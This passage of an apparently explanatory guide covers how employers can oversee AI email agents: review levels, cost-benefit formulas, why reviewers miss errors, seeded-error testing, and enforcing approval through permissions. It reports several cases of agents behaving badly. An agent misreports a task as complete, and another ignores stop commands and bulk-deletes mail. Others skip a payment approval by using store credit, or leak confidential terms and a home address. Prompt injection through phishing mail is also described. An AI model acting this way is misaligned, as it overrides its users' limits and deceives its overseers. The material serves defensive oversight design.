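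An action also needs stricter review if it commits the company, for example by quoting a price, promising a date, accepting someone else's terms or admitting fault. An action counts as a commitment if the recipient could reasonably take it as a promise, whether or not the agent had permission to make it. Amounts of money make convenient thresholds for review. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set sum, and an employer could set a similar limit for quotations.

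An action's effect on people matters in decisions other than hiring and dismissal. An agent might change someone's shift, pass on a complaint about a colleague, or refuse to give a customer in financial trouble more time to pay. In each case, a mistake can harm someone who had no say in how closely the action was reviewed.

To protect confidentiality, the employer has to consider what the agent can read as well as what the message reveals. IMDA warns that the risk grows if an agent keeps sensitive data in memory between sessions, since one customer's discount could then appear in another customer's email. Employees may not hold back such messages on their own. When Wheeler and colleagues controlled for other factors, survey respondents' privacy concerns did not predict how much they wanted to automate. The survey covered hypothetical tasks, many of them outside work, so it is weak evidence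 about office behaviour, but it is still a reason to set a rule instead of relying on each employee's caution.

The agent's past record is less useful when the task or the model is new. A low error rate on last month's invoice questions is weak evidence of how the agent will handle its first email about a product recall, or how it will perform after the vendor replaces the underlying model. Mail from strangers also carries the risk of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI in the text it reads. The agencies describe phishing emails that persuade an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

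An agent that takes many actions can do more harm, and people have less time to check each one. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns that people who must constantly approve actions stop paying attention. A high volume of messages is therefore a better reason to set narrow limits on the agent than to add an approval queue.

Finally, the recipient may expect the employee's own judgment, as with a reference for a former colleague, an apology for a missed delivery or advice on which machine to buy. One test is whether the recipient would feel misled on learning that the employee had not thought about the message. The employee may also want to keep some of this work. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation.

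It is better to set the level of review by an action's most serious criterion than by its average score across all seven. On a scale from 1 to 5, an action that nobody can undo might score 5 for irreversibility and 1 on the other six criteria. Its average would be about 1.6, which would make the action look safe.

### How published schemes compare

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays. They illustrate these with an agent that a user has asked to research the economic effects of generative AI:

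- As an *operator*, the user plans the work and the agent helps when she asks, for instance by suggesting search terms.
- As a *collaborator*, she divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them.
- As a *consultant*, she comments on a plan that the agent leads, but may be unable to edit its work directly.
- As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
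- As an *observer*, she can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot change the agent's course.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can be designed to ask before each step, and a weak one can safely work alone on a simple task. An employer therefore doesn't have to loosen its review when a vendor releases a better model, although a lower measured error rate would be a good reason to do so.

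Feng and colleagues also propose a way to test how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a human then gets more involved each round until the success rate reaches a chosen threshold. An employer could try this on last month's customer email without sending any replies. But the test measures typical performance, so it would probably miss rare disasters.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also uses the same levels and requires stricter controls as autonomy rises. It traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment.

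IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' work into four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a human approves every action, and at the loosest, the agent acts alone and someone may audit its actions later. IMDA separately considers what the agent can do, because an agent that works alone but can only read files is less dangerous than one that can also send them.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, applied similar ideas when it gave its internal IT requests to an agent. It first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who made the request confirms it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must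 approve the agent's solution. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The case study contains no error rates, and Dayos has an interest in presenting its product well. The case study also shows how hard it can be to sort actions by level of review. It puts "access requests" in the most automated group and "permission modifications" in the group the agent may not touch, yet granting someone access usually means modifying a permission.

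CISA and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They don't use a scale, but they advise requiring human approval "where the cost of error is high" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive), for example before an agent deletes critical records. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in a notice about an AI incident in August.

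IMDA and the agencies mainly disagree over whether human approval makes a high-stakes task suitable for an agent. IMDA thinks it can, and recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The agencies would mostly keep agents away from such tasks, although their advice on approval assumes that some high-stakes actions will remain. Read strictly, their guidance would stop the sales manager's agent from handling confidential contract terms even if she approved every message. The agencies mainly worry about attackers, who may be able to get around an approval step if they control the agent. An employer can come close to satisfying both sides by using an AI tool that can draft the quotation but not send it.

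The word "approval" also means different things in these schemes. At IMDA's strictest degree, a human approves everything, while at Feng and colleagues' second-loosest level, the agent asks the human "approver" only about selected actions. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and they worry that an approver who is rarely involved will agree without thinking. A vendor that advertises "human approval" could mean either arrangement, so the employer should ask which actions wait for a human and who or what selects them.

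Feng and colleagues are more sceptical of full autonomy than IMDA. They suggest its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except where human intervention makes the result worse or the agent works in a closed environment. They differ partly because they define full autonomy differently. Feng and colleagues' observer can only stop the agent, whereas at Dayos the employee who asked for help can reject the solution.

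### Setting limits in advance

A reviewer who approves messages one at a time can miss a problem that appears only across many of them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "secretary agent" that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, but a disproportionate share of the refusals go to her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She regards supervising students as an important duty, so she could have approved every refusal and still objected to the result.

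The agent also handles dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of having it. Baum and colleagues want her to set the terms before the agent starts. She would specify four things, shown here as they might look for the sales manager:

- *Purposes*: answer existing customers within one working day.
- *Boundaries*: never state a price or delivery date, and never forward a customer's file.
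- *Considerations* for cases the rules don't settle: a customer with a late order comes before a new enquiry.
- *Triggers* that bring in a human: a complaint, a mention of a lawyer or an unfamiliar kind of request.

Afterwards she reviews what the agent did over days or weeks, looks for patterns and revises the terms. Baum and colleagues see this as an addition to approval, because the triggers determine when a human has to step in.

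A list of limits may create only an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that the documents and inspections could become "oversight theatre", and that the method requires a lot from the person in charge. A manager who never looks at her agent's record has no more control than one who approves every action without reading it. The agent may also ignore its limits. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which testers deliberately tried to make working agents fail and found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. They conclude that if agents can't meet the conditions in a high-risk use, organisations should postpone that use.

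This objection applies most to limits that exist only as written instructions to the model, and less to those that other software enforces, for example by blocking any unapproved message that contains a price. But no filter can enforce the rule "late orders come first", so the manager has to check the record to see whether the model followed it.

Limits set in advance don't meet every legal requirement either. Baum and colleagues argue that such limits are compatible with the human oversight the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But under the UK regulator's draft guidance, designing a system does not count as human involvement in a particular decision.

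They also argue that the person who sets the terms owes others an explanation when harm occurs, even if she did nothing wrong. That seems reasonable for a researcher who configures her own agent, but it is unfair to a sales manager whose IT department wrote the terms. In that case, the department should explain what happened.

### What review costs and what it saves

Where the law leaves the choice open, the employer can estimate whether a review is worth the time. It pays if:

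> error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of the reviewer's time

The *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer finds. In this example, the sales manager's time costs 40 euros an hour, or about 0.67 euros a minute, and she catches 60% of errors. These figures, like the error rates and costs in the table, are assumptions that an employer should replace with its own figures.

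| Kind of message | Error rate | Cost of an error | Review saves, per message | Review costs, per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 1% | €10 | €0.06 | €0.67 (1 minute) |
| Routine replies | 2% | €50 | €0.60 | €0.67 (1 minute) |
| Prices and terms | 2% | €2,000 | €24.00 | €2.00 (3 minutes) |

Reading all 240 scheduling notes would cost 160 euros a week and save about 14, while reviewing the 32 messages about prices, dates and terms would cost 64 euros and save 768.

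Neither result depends much on the exact assumptions. Reviewing scheduling notes would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than 11% of them wrong. Reviewing prices is worthwhile as long as the manager catches more than one in 20 errors.

For routine replies, the costs and benefits of review are too close to give a clear answer. Review would save more than it costs if an error cost 60 euros instead of 50, or if she could read each reply in 50 seconds. Sampling is a sensible compromise in such a case. If she reads 12 of the 120 replies each week, she will find an error only about once every seven weeks, so the sample prevents very little harm by itself. But it would alert her to a large rise in the error rate. At a rate of 10%, she would find about three errors a month.

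A review that saves more money than it costs may still miss too many errors. Of the 32 messages a week about prices and terms, an average of 0.64 contain an error, and the manager misses 40% of those. The roughly 13 errors missed each year cost about 27,000 euros. The employer should therefore also reduce the number of errors, for instance by having software insert prices from the price list.

The formula leaves out some drawbacks of review, such as the delay while a customer waits for approval and the time the manager spends on false alarms. Including them would further weaken the case for reviewing scheduling notes but is unlikely to change the result for prices.

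### Why averages miss rare, large losses

Suppose one routine reply in 10,000 has another customer's contract attached, and each such mistake costs 100,000 euros. This adds 10 euros to the expected cost of every routine reply. At the same catch rate, review saves an extra 6 euros per reply, well above the 67 cents it costs.

The employer would probably not discover this from a trial. In three months the agent sends about 1,560 routine replies, and there is an 86% chance that none of them contains the mistake. If none does, the employer would calculate its average from the trial and conclude that nobody needs to read these messages.

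The formula also treats each message separately, although errors can have a common cause. If the agent works from an outdated price list, all 32 messages could be wrong in the same week, at a cost of 64,000 euros. IMDA gives the example of one invented stock figure leading to a series of wrong orders. Attackers are a further problem because the errors they cause are not random. Someone who hides an instruction in an email will aim for the most damaging action the agent's permissions allow.

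If a mistake could cause a loss that the company couldn't absorb, the employer should first make that mistake impossible or much less likely. It could deny the agent access to other customers' files, or hold every message with an attachment for approval. Either measure works even if nobody knows how often the mistake would occur.

### Messages about jobs and applications

The formula gives the wrong answer for the eight messages about someone's job or application because it leaves out that person's losses. If the agent wrongly rejects a good applicant, the employer may hire someone nearly as good and never learn of the mistake. The employer then loses almost nothing, so the formula results in no review.

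Fairness requires a human to take part in such decisions even where the law doesn't, because the employer chose the system and benefits from it, while the applicant usually can't see how it works or avoid it. The manager should make the decision herself and use AI only to draft the message. Even an interview invitation should get a quick check, because an applicant who gets the wrong time may lose her chance at the job.

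### The sales manager's settings

| Messages per week | Level of review | Her time per week |
|---|---|---|
| 240 scheduling notes and acknowledgements | Monitoring only, with an occasional look at whose meetings the agent declined | A few minutes |
| 120 routine replies | Sending within fixed limits, with a sample of 12 | 12 minutes |
| 32 prices, dates and terms | Approval before sending | 96 minutes |
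| 8 about jobs and applications | Draft that she edits and sends, after making the decision herself | 24 minutes, plus the time to decide |

This takes two hours and 12 minutes a week, not counting the monitoring and the decisions themselves. Reading all 400 messages at the same speeds would take eight hours. She doesn't use a veto window for anything, because the scheduling notes aren't worth interrupting her for, and a price shouldn't go out just because she was in a meeting and missed the window.

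The settings work only if each message ends up in the right group. If the agent sorts its own messages and mistakes one price message in 20 for a routine reply, an average of 1.6 a week skip approval. At 24 euros each, that costs about 38 euros a week. Simple rules are safer, such as holding any message that mentions an amount of money, has an attachment or goes to a new recipient. These rules will also delay some harmless messages, but that is a reasonable trade-off for catching the others.

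At the start, nobody knows the agent's error rates. The manager could approve every routine reply for the first month, which would take her nearly two extra hours a week. After about 500 replies, the employer would have its own figures to put into the formula. It could then decide whether to move to sampling, and record the reason if it does.

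## Why reviewers miss errors, and how to set up a review that finds them

The figures for the sales manager's mailbox were based on her finding 60% of the errors in the messages she reviews. That rate may be too high. In a test published in August 2026, people approving an AI agent's actions caught about 14% of the dangerous ones.

Researchers doubted the effectiveness of human review before AI agents were common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. The policies rested on the assumption that people can do this effectively, but Green thought the evidence suggested they can't. He argued that such policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty tool and blame whoever was supposed to check it. He wanted institutions to justify both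 the algorithm and the oversight before using them. Later experiments mostly support his doubts but show that some kinds of review work much better than others.

### Following the recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested automation bias in a hiring task. The 528 participants saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's.

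Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the "AI" recommended only the white candidates for well-paid jobs, about 90% of participants' selections had a white majority, compared with about 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. With milder bias, modelled on real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations.

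People who distrusted the AI's advice were still influenced by it. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no measurable difference. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

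The participants were paid volunteers choosing among invented people, and professional recruiters might do better. Because the four candidates in each round were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable way to break the tie. The bias appears only across many choices, so a manager who reviews one shortlist at a time can't see it, just as the research-group leader couldn't see the pattern in her agent's refusals.

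### Too many requests and too little time

The best data on how people handle a high volume of approval requests come from coding agents, which can ask the user for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

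To test how closely people read approval requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The sales manager would pass that point every day if she had to approve all 80 of her agent's daily messages.

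Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers weren't working on their own code, which probably made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Some of the decline may also occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

Many users avoid approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, that share rises to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Growing trust is one explanation, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, points out that repeated approval can also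 come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows what this can cost. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (A few reports involved both problems.)

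Employers can create the same pressure by giving reviewers too little time. If the sales manager has two hours a week to approve all 400 messages, she has 18 seconds for each. That is enough time to read about 70 words at an ordinary speed, but not to open the price list as well. If she approves only the 40 messages about prices, terms and jobs, she has three minutes for each.

Under the earlier assumptions, the 32 messages about prices and terms contain about two errors every three weeks. A reviewer who catches 14% of those errors finds one roughly every 11 weeks, while a reviewer who catches 60% finds one every two and a half weeks. The 14% figure comes from coding, so it only illustrates how many errors someone hurriedly approving email might catch.

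### What the reviewer can't see

A reviewer who reads "We can deliver by 14 March" can't tell from the sentence whether the goods are in stock, no matter how long they spend on it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself.

Approval screens often make this worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared how different systems ask for approval. Some asked only whether to allow the action, with no context, which left users "essentially guessing". Most requests in commercial products showed a raw command on a single line. Products gave more information when asking about file changes or whole plans, so users got the least help with the requests they saw most often.

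The worst errors may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents fail their users, then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples. Users expected the more severe types of failure to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 types. These are expectations rather than measured catch rates, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, which is a reason to show new reviewers real errors from the company's own mail. But this may be partly because people are less likely to know they have experienced a failure that is hard to notice.

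A reviewer can't rely on the agent's account either. In about a tenth of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, the agent had misreported its actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting that file as updated. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that evidence from outside the model's account should establish whether a task succeeded. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof that someone has effective control.

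### Approval after the real choice

By the time a finished letter reaches the reviewer, the agent has already decided what to say and which facts to rely on.

People seem to engage more when they are asked to review earlier. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a different approach, so these figures don't measure how many errors people catch. But users read a plan before the work begins, when they can still easily change its direction.

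In 763 of the 6,623 failures on Reddit, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. The reviewer therefore has to compare the final message with what she decided, even if she approved the plan.

Before drafting a quotation, the agent can ask the sales manager what discount she wants to offer. She then chooses the discount herself instead of accepting or rejecting a polished email that already offers 8%.

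### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the difficult cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents do the same to the people who oversee them. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence is users' own accounts of losing concentration.

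More direct evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

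A sales manager who has approved AI quotations for a year may no longer remember the prices, so a wrong one won't look wrong to her. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while with an agent the user authorises steps in a task already under way. Their argument is convincing for an agent working at high speed, but less so for one that sends email, which can usually wait until the user has checked it.

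### Where review has worked

Doctors' replies to patients closely parallel the manager's mail, because in both cases AI writes a draft and a professional sends it under her own name. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live trials, clinicians used relatively few of the drafts, and nearly all of those needed editing. Many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

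*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulation with messages from teenagers' accounts, in which GPT-4 recognised only 76% of the messages written by someone else, such as a parent. Clinicians may have to fix this kind of mistake, and a doctor who knows the family has a good chance of spotting it.

The trials don't show that clinicians found every error, since many edits may have concerned tone or length. But the clinicians clearly did more than click to approve. They knew the patients and would otherwise have written the replies themselves, and they could change one sentence without rejecting the whole draft. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were approving commands in a project they didn't own.

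The order in which people see information also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI suggestion, such as by having them decide first. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when they saw only the suggestion and an explanation, though they still followed some. They also liked these designs less, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a review process.

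### Setting up the review

The most useful change is to require fewer approvals and reserve them for the messages that matter, as the sales manager's settings already do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets his coding agent work without asking him, but checks each review it writes of other teams' code before the agent sends it. This is a vendor's customer story, but the division makes sense because mistakes in those reviews affect his colleagues.

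Software can take over checks that need no judgment, such as whether a quoted price matches the price list. In Anthropic's test, its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. An earlier version did worse on a small set of 52 real mistakes, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In the sales manager's case, software can confirm the price while she considers whether the customer should get a discount.

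Each remaining request should show the evidence as well as the draft. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary of the action, a signal of how easily someone can undo it, the reason for it, and a way to modify it. For an email offering 8% off a $50,000 order, the screen might look like this:

| The screen shows | Example |
|---|---|
| What will happen | Northfield Tools offers the order for $46,000 |
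| What the customer wrote | "Could you do 8% if we sign this week?" |
| The source | List price $50,000; the manager's limit is 5% |
| The reason | The customer asked for 8%, which is above the limit |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Probably not once the customer accepts |
| Her choices | Send, edit, refuse or pass to a colleague |
| If she doesn't answer | The email waits |

The reviewer should see the price and the customer's words directly from the company's records, because an agent that misread the email will repeat the mistake in its summary. The agent's reason should be a short claim that the reviewer can check. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated check, because a persuasive one could lead the check to approve something dangerous. People can be persuaded too, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust.

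When an agent recommends a decision, the reviewer should record her own view before she sees the recommendation. If the agent has ranked 60 job applications, the manager can read ten chosen at random before looking at the ranking and note whom she would interview. This takes half an hour at three minutes each. If she likes an applicant whom the agent ranked near the bottom, she has a reason to examine the rest of the ranking. This step would waste time for a reply with an old invoice attached.

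A second reviewer is worth adding when a single mistake could be serious, as with a dismissal or an unusually large discount. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 16%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the gain is smaller and may be close to zero. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. A sales manager who earns commission on the order may be too willing to accept a discount, so someone in finance would be a better second reviewer.

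The manager has to schedule time for review, or she will spend it on other work. She can check her 40 messages in five daily sessions of 24 minutes, with eight messages in each. That is well below the number at which Anthropic's testers were catching almost nothing. She could also write two or three quotations a week without AI to stay familiar with the prices.

Finally, refusing a message must not count against the reviewer. An employer that measures reviewers by how many messages they clear encourages them to approve. Requiring her to write an explanation and a new email when she refuses, while letting her approve with one click, also discourages refusal. She should be able to send the message back with a short note, and she should not be blamed for the customer's wait.

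### Warning signs

The employer can look for signs that review has become nominal, but each of them can have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| She approves nearly everything for months | The drafts are good | Have a colleague re-read a sample without seeing her decisions |
| She decides within seconds | The message is short, or she already knows the case | See whether longer and riskier messages take her more time |
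| She never edits a draft | The text comes from a fixed template | Look at drafts that need judgment, where some edits are normal |
| She approves messages in bulk | She read them all first and then clicked | See whether she opened each message and its source |
| She refuses less as the day goes on | The difficult messages arrive in the morning | Compare similar messages at different times of day |

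Mitchell and colleagues suggest another sign, which is that a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show how well someone is reviewing, because it also depends on how many errors there were to find. At the 2% error rate assumed earlier, the week's 32 messages about prices and terms will contain no errors in just over half of all weeks. In those weeks, a perfect reviewer and someone who reads nothing will both approve every message.

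If reviewers never refuse a correct message, the relationship is:

> approval rate = 1 − error rate × catch rate

A reviewer who approves 98% of an agent's actions may be catching every error from an agent that errs 2% of the time, or only one in ten errors from an agent that errs 20% of the time. To find out which, the employer has to measure the catch rate directly.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

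A *seeded error* is a known mistake that the employer places in the review queue to see whether the reviewer finds it. Airport security uses the same method when software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag.

The employer should base the seeded errors on ones the agent has made, including some that the reviewer can find only by opening the source. The software must block a seeded message from being sent even if she approves it, and should tell her straight afterwards that it was a test. Seeded messages about jobs should use invented applicants.

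Reviewers should know that some messages are seeded with errors, but not which ones. The seeded errors also need to be rare, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A queue full of seeded errors would therefore make the sales manager look better at catching errors than she normally is.

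If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 seeded errors, her measured catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. At a true rate of 36%, she would find 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and at 81% she would find 12 or fewer about as rarely. The calculation assumes that the errors are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't change her chance of finding another.

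Even the bottom of that range is well above the one in 20 needed to justify reviewing prices. On the earlier assumptions, the errors she misses would still cost between about 13,000 and 43,000 euros a year, depending on where she falls in the range.

With 100 seeded errors and 60 found, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%, but at one seeded error a week, that would take nearly two years. Five managers who do the same work could together complete 20 in four weeks, though the combined result would hide differences between them. The employer should also be careful about claiming an improvement. If the manager's score rises from 12 to 17 out of 20 after a change to the screen, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the change had no effect.

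It is often more useful to know which errors a reviewer misses than how many. Suppose she catches 12 of 20: all six wrong prices, five of six wrong attachments, but only one of eight impossible delivery dates. She is reading carefully but can't see the stock level, which she needs to check the dates, so the employer should add it to the screen rather than tell her to concentrate.

Seeding test errors also monitors staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the results to judge performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work towards it. A manager who fears missing a test error may refuse every message that looks slightly unusual. The employer should therefore also count how many correct messages she refuses, and respond to missed errors with a break, better information or training before considering discipline.

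## Enforcing approval through permissions and software

Requiring approval has little effect if the agent can act without it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent she ran on a computer at home. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

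The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was too big for the agent's working memory, so the software condensed earlier text to make room, a step called *compaction*. Yue says her instruction was lost in this step and the agent began deleting mail in bulk. Her screenshot shows that she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut it down there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

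Yue wasn't sure she had the whole explanation. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

### Instructions and permissions

Instructing an agent to get approval doesn't guarantee that it will. The model reads the instruction as text, along with emails and the results of its earlier commands. It usually follows the instruction, but compaction can remove the text from its context, another instruction can contradict it, or the model can misread it. The agent can then act without approval unless something else blocks the action.

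Withholding a permission limits what an agent can do, because the mail server checks permissions regardless of what the model has read or forgotten. With read-only access, OpenClaw could still have lost the instruction and tried to delete the emails, but the server would have blocked the deletions. Yue only wanted suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough.

Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to get approval before acting. That rule is also text, and although it may last longer than a chat message if the software reloads it after each compaction, the agent could still delete mail.

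Employers still need instructions for matters that a mail server can't judge, such as whether a reply is tactful.

### Limits on sending

The agent should have permission to draft, but not send, messages that Dana Reed, the sales manager, should send herself. Microsoft 365 has separate permissions for changing mail and for sending it, so an administrator can grant only the first. That permission also allows deletion, so this restriction would not have protected Yue's inbox. Gmail's standard permissions have combined drafting with sending, so an employer that uses Gmail may need software between the agent and the mailbox that can save drafts but gives the agent no way to send them. In either system, the administrator should have the agent try to send a test message and check that the attempt fails.

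An AI agent with permission to send messages can send ones that nobody anticipated. In November 2025 a startup founder offered to sell a company to Zoho, a software firm, and disclosed what another bidder had offered. Zoho's Sridhar Vembu then received a second email, in which the founder's "browser AI agent" apologised for disclosing confidential information. The Hans India's *AI Agent Leaks Startup's Confidential Deal* reports that the founder had not reviewed the apology, although this relies on the account of Vembu, who received the email. The apology could not undo the disclosure, and it confirmed that the other bidder's price was confidential.

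When an agent does need to send messages, the software that holds risky ones for Dana's approval can also restrict recipients, for example to addresses in the customer database.

Recipient limits don't help when the job involves strangers. In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He told the Los Angeles Times (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, 2026) that Muse agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this. A rule that held every message containing his address for his approval could have prevented it.

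### Approval outside the model

An approval step is reliable only if the agent can't skip it or complete it. One way to build it is with a separate sending service:

1. The agent submits a finished message to the service and has no other way to send it.
2. The service stores that version and shows it to Dana.
3. Dana approves it with her own sign-in, which the agent can't use.
4. The service sends the stored version. If anyone changes the text, the recipients or the attachments, she has to approve it again.

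The third step fails if the agent controls Dana's browser while she is signed in, because it can click "approve" itself. In that case, she should approve messages on another device or confirm with a fingerprint or security key.

The approval step must also cover every way of performing the action. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes how Annica Benning's shopping agent sent her a link to approve a bikini purchase. She says she never approved it, but the agent bought the bikini anyway. According to her, the software required approval for credit card payments, and the agent had paid with store credit. Similarly, an employer might hold every email containing a price for approval but forget that the agent can put the same price in a calendar invitation, a chat message or a shared document.

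### Delays, rate limits and a stop button

If a message doesn't need approval, the sending service can still delay it for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it if they notice a problem.

A *rate limit* caps how many actions the agent can take in a given time. Dana's agent averages about ten messages an hour over an eight-hour day, so a limit of 20 an hour leaves room for busy periods. Suppose the agent starts sending wrong delivery dates and Dana notices after half an hour. Without a limit, it could have sent 360 messages at a rate of one every five seconds. If the service spaces messages evenly at 20 an hour, the agent will have submitted only about ten, and if each is held for ten minutes before it goes out, Dana can still cancel about three.

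Deletions and calendar changes need their own limits. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of Yue's emails.

Yue's messages from her phone failed because they were more requests to the model. A stop button should bypass the model. It should block the agent's account, cancel waiting messages and end any running task. Dana should be able to use it from any phone or computer, as should her colleague Sam Ortiz when she is away.

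Withdrawing the agent's permission may not be enough to stop it, because some systems issue temporary access passes that keep working for an hour or so. The sending service should also refuse the agent's requests. To test this, the employer can start a harmless task, press the stop button on a phone and count the actions the agent still takes.

Stopping the agent doesn't recover information it has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that there is "no taking back" that data, and that it can be unclear how developers store it. The employer should therefore limit the agent's read access from the start.

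### Whose account the agent uses

With delegated access, an agent usually inherits the employee's permissions. In *Slack's Rob Seaman says 2026 will mark true adoption of agentic AI* (Shinde, 2026), Seaman, Slack's chief executive, says the company's assistant "can access what you can access". He considers this a strength because the assistant knows what the employee is working on. But most employees can open far more than they ever do. Dana may still have access to the files of a project that ended two years ago, and an agent could find and quote them in seconds.

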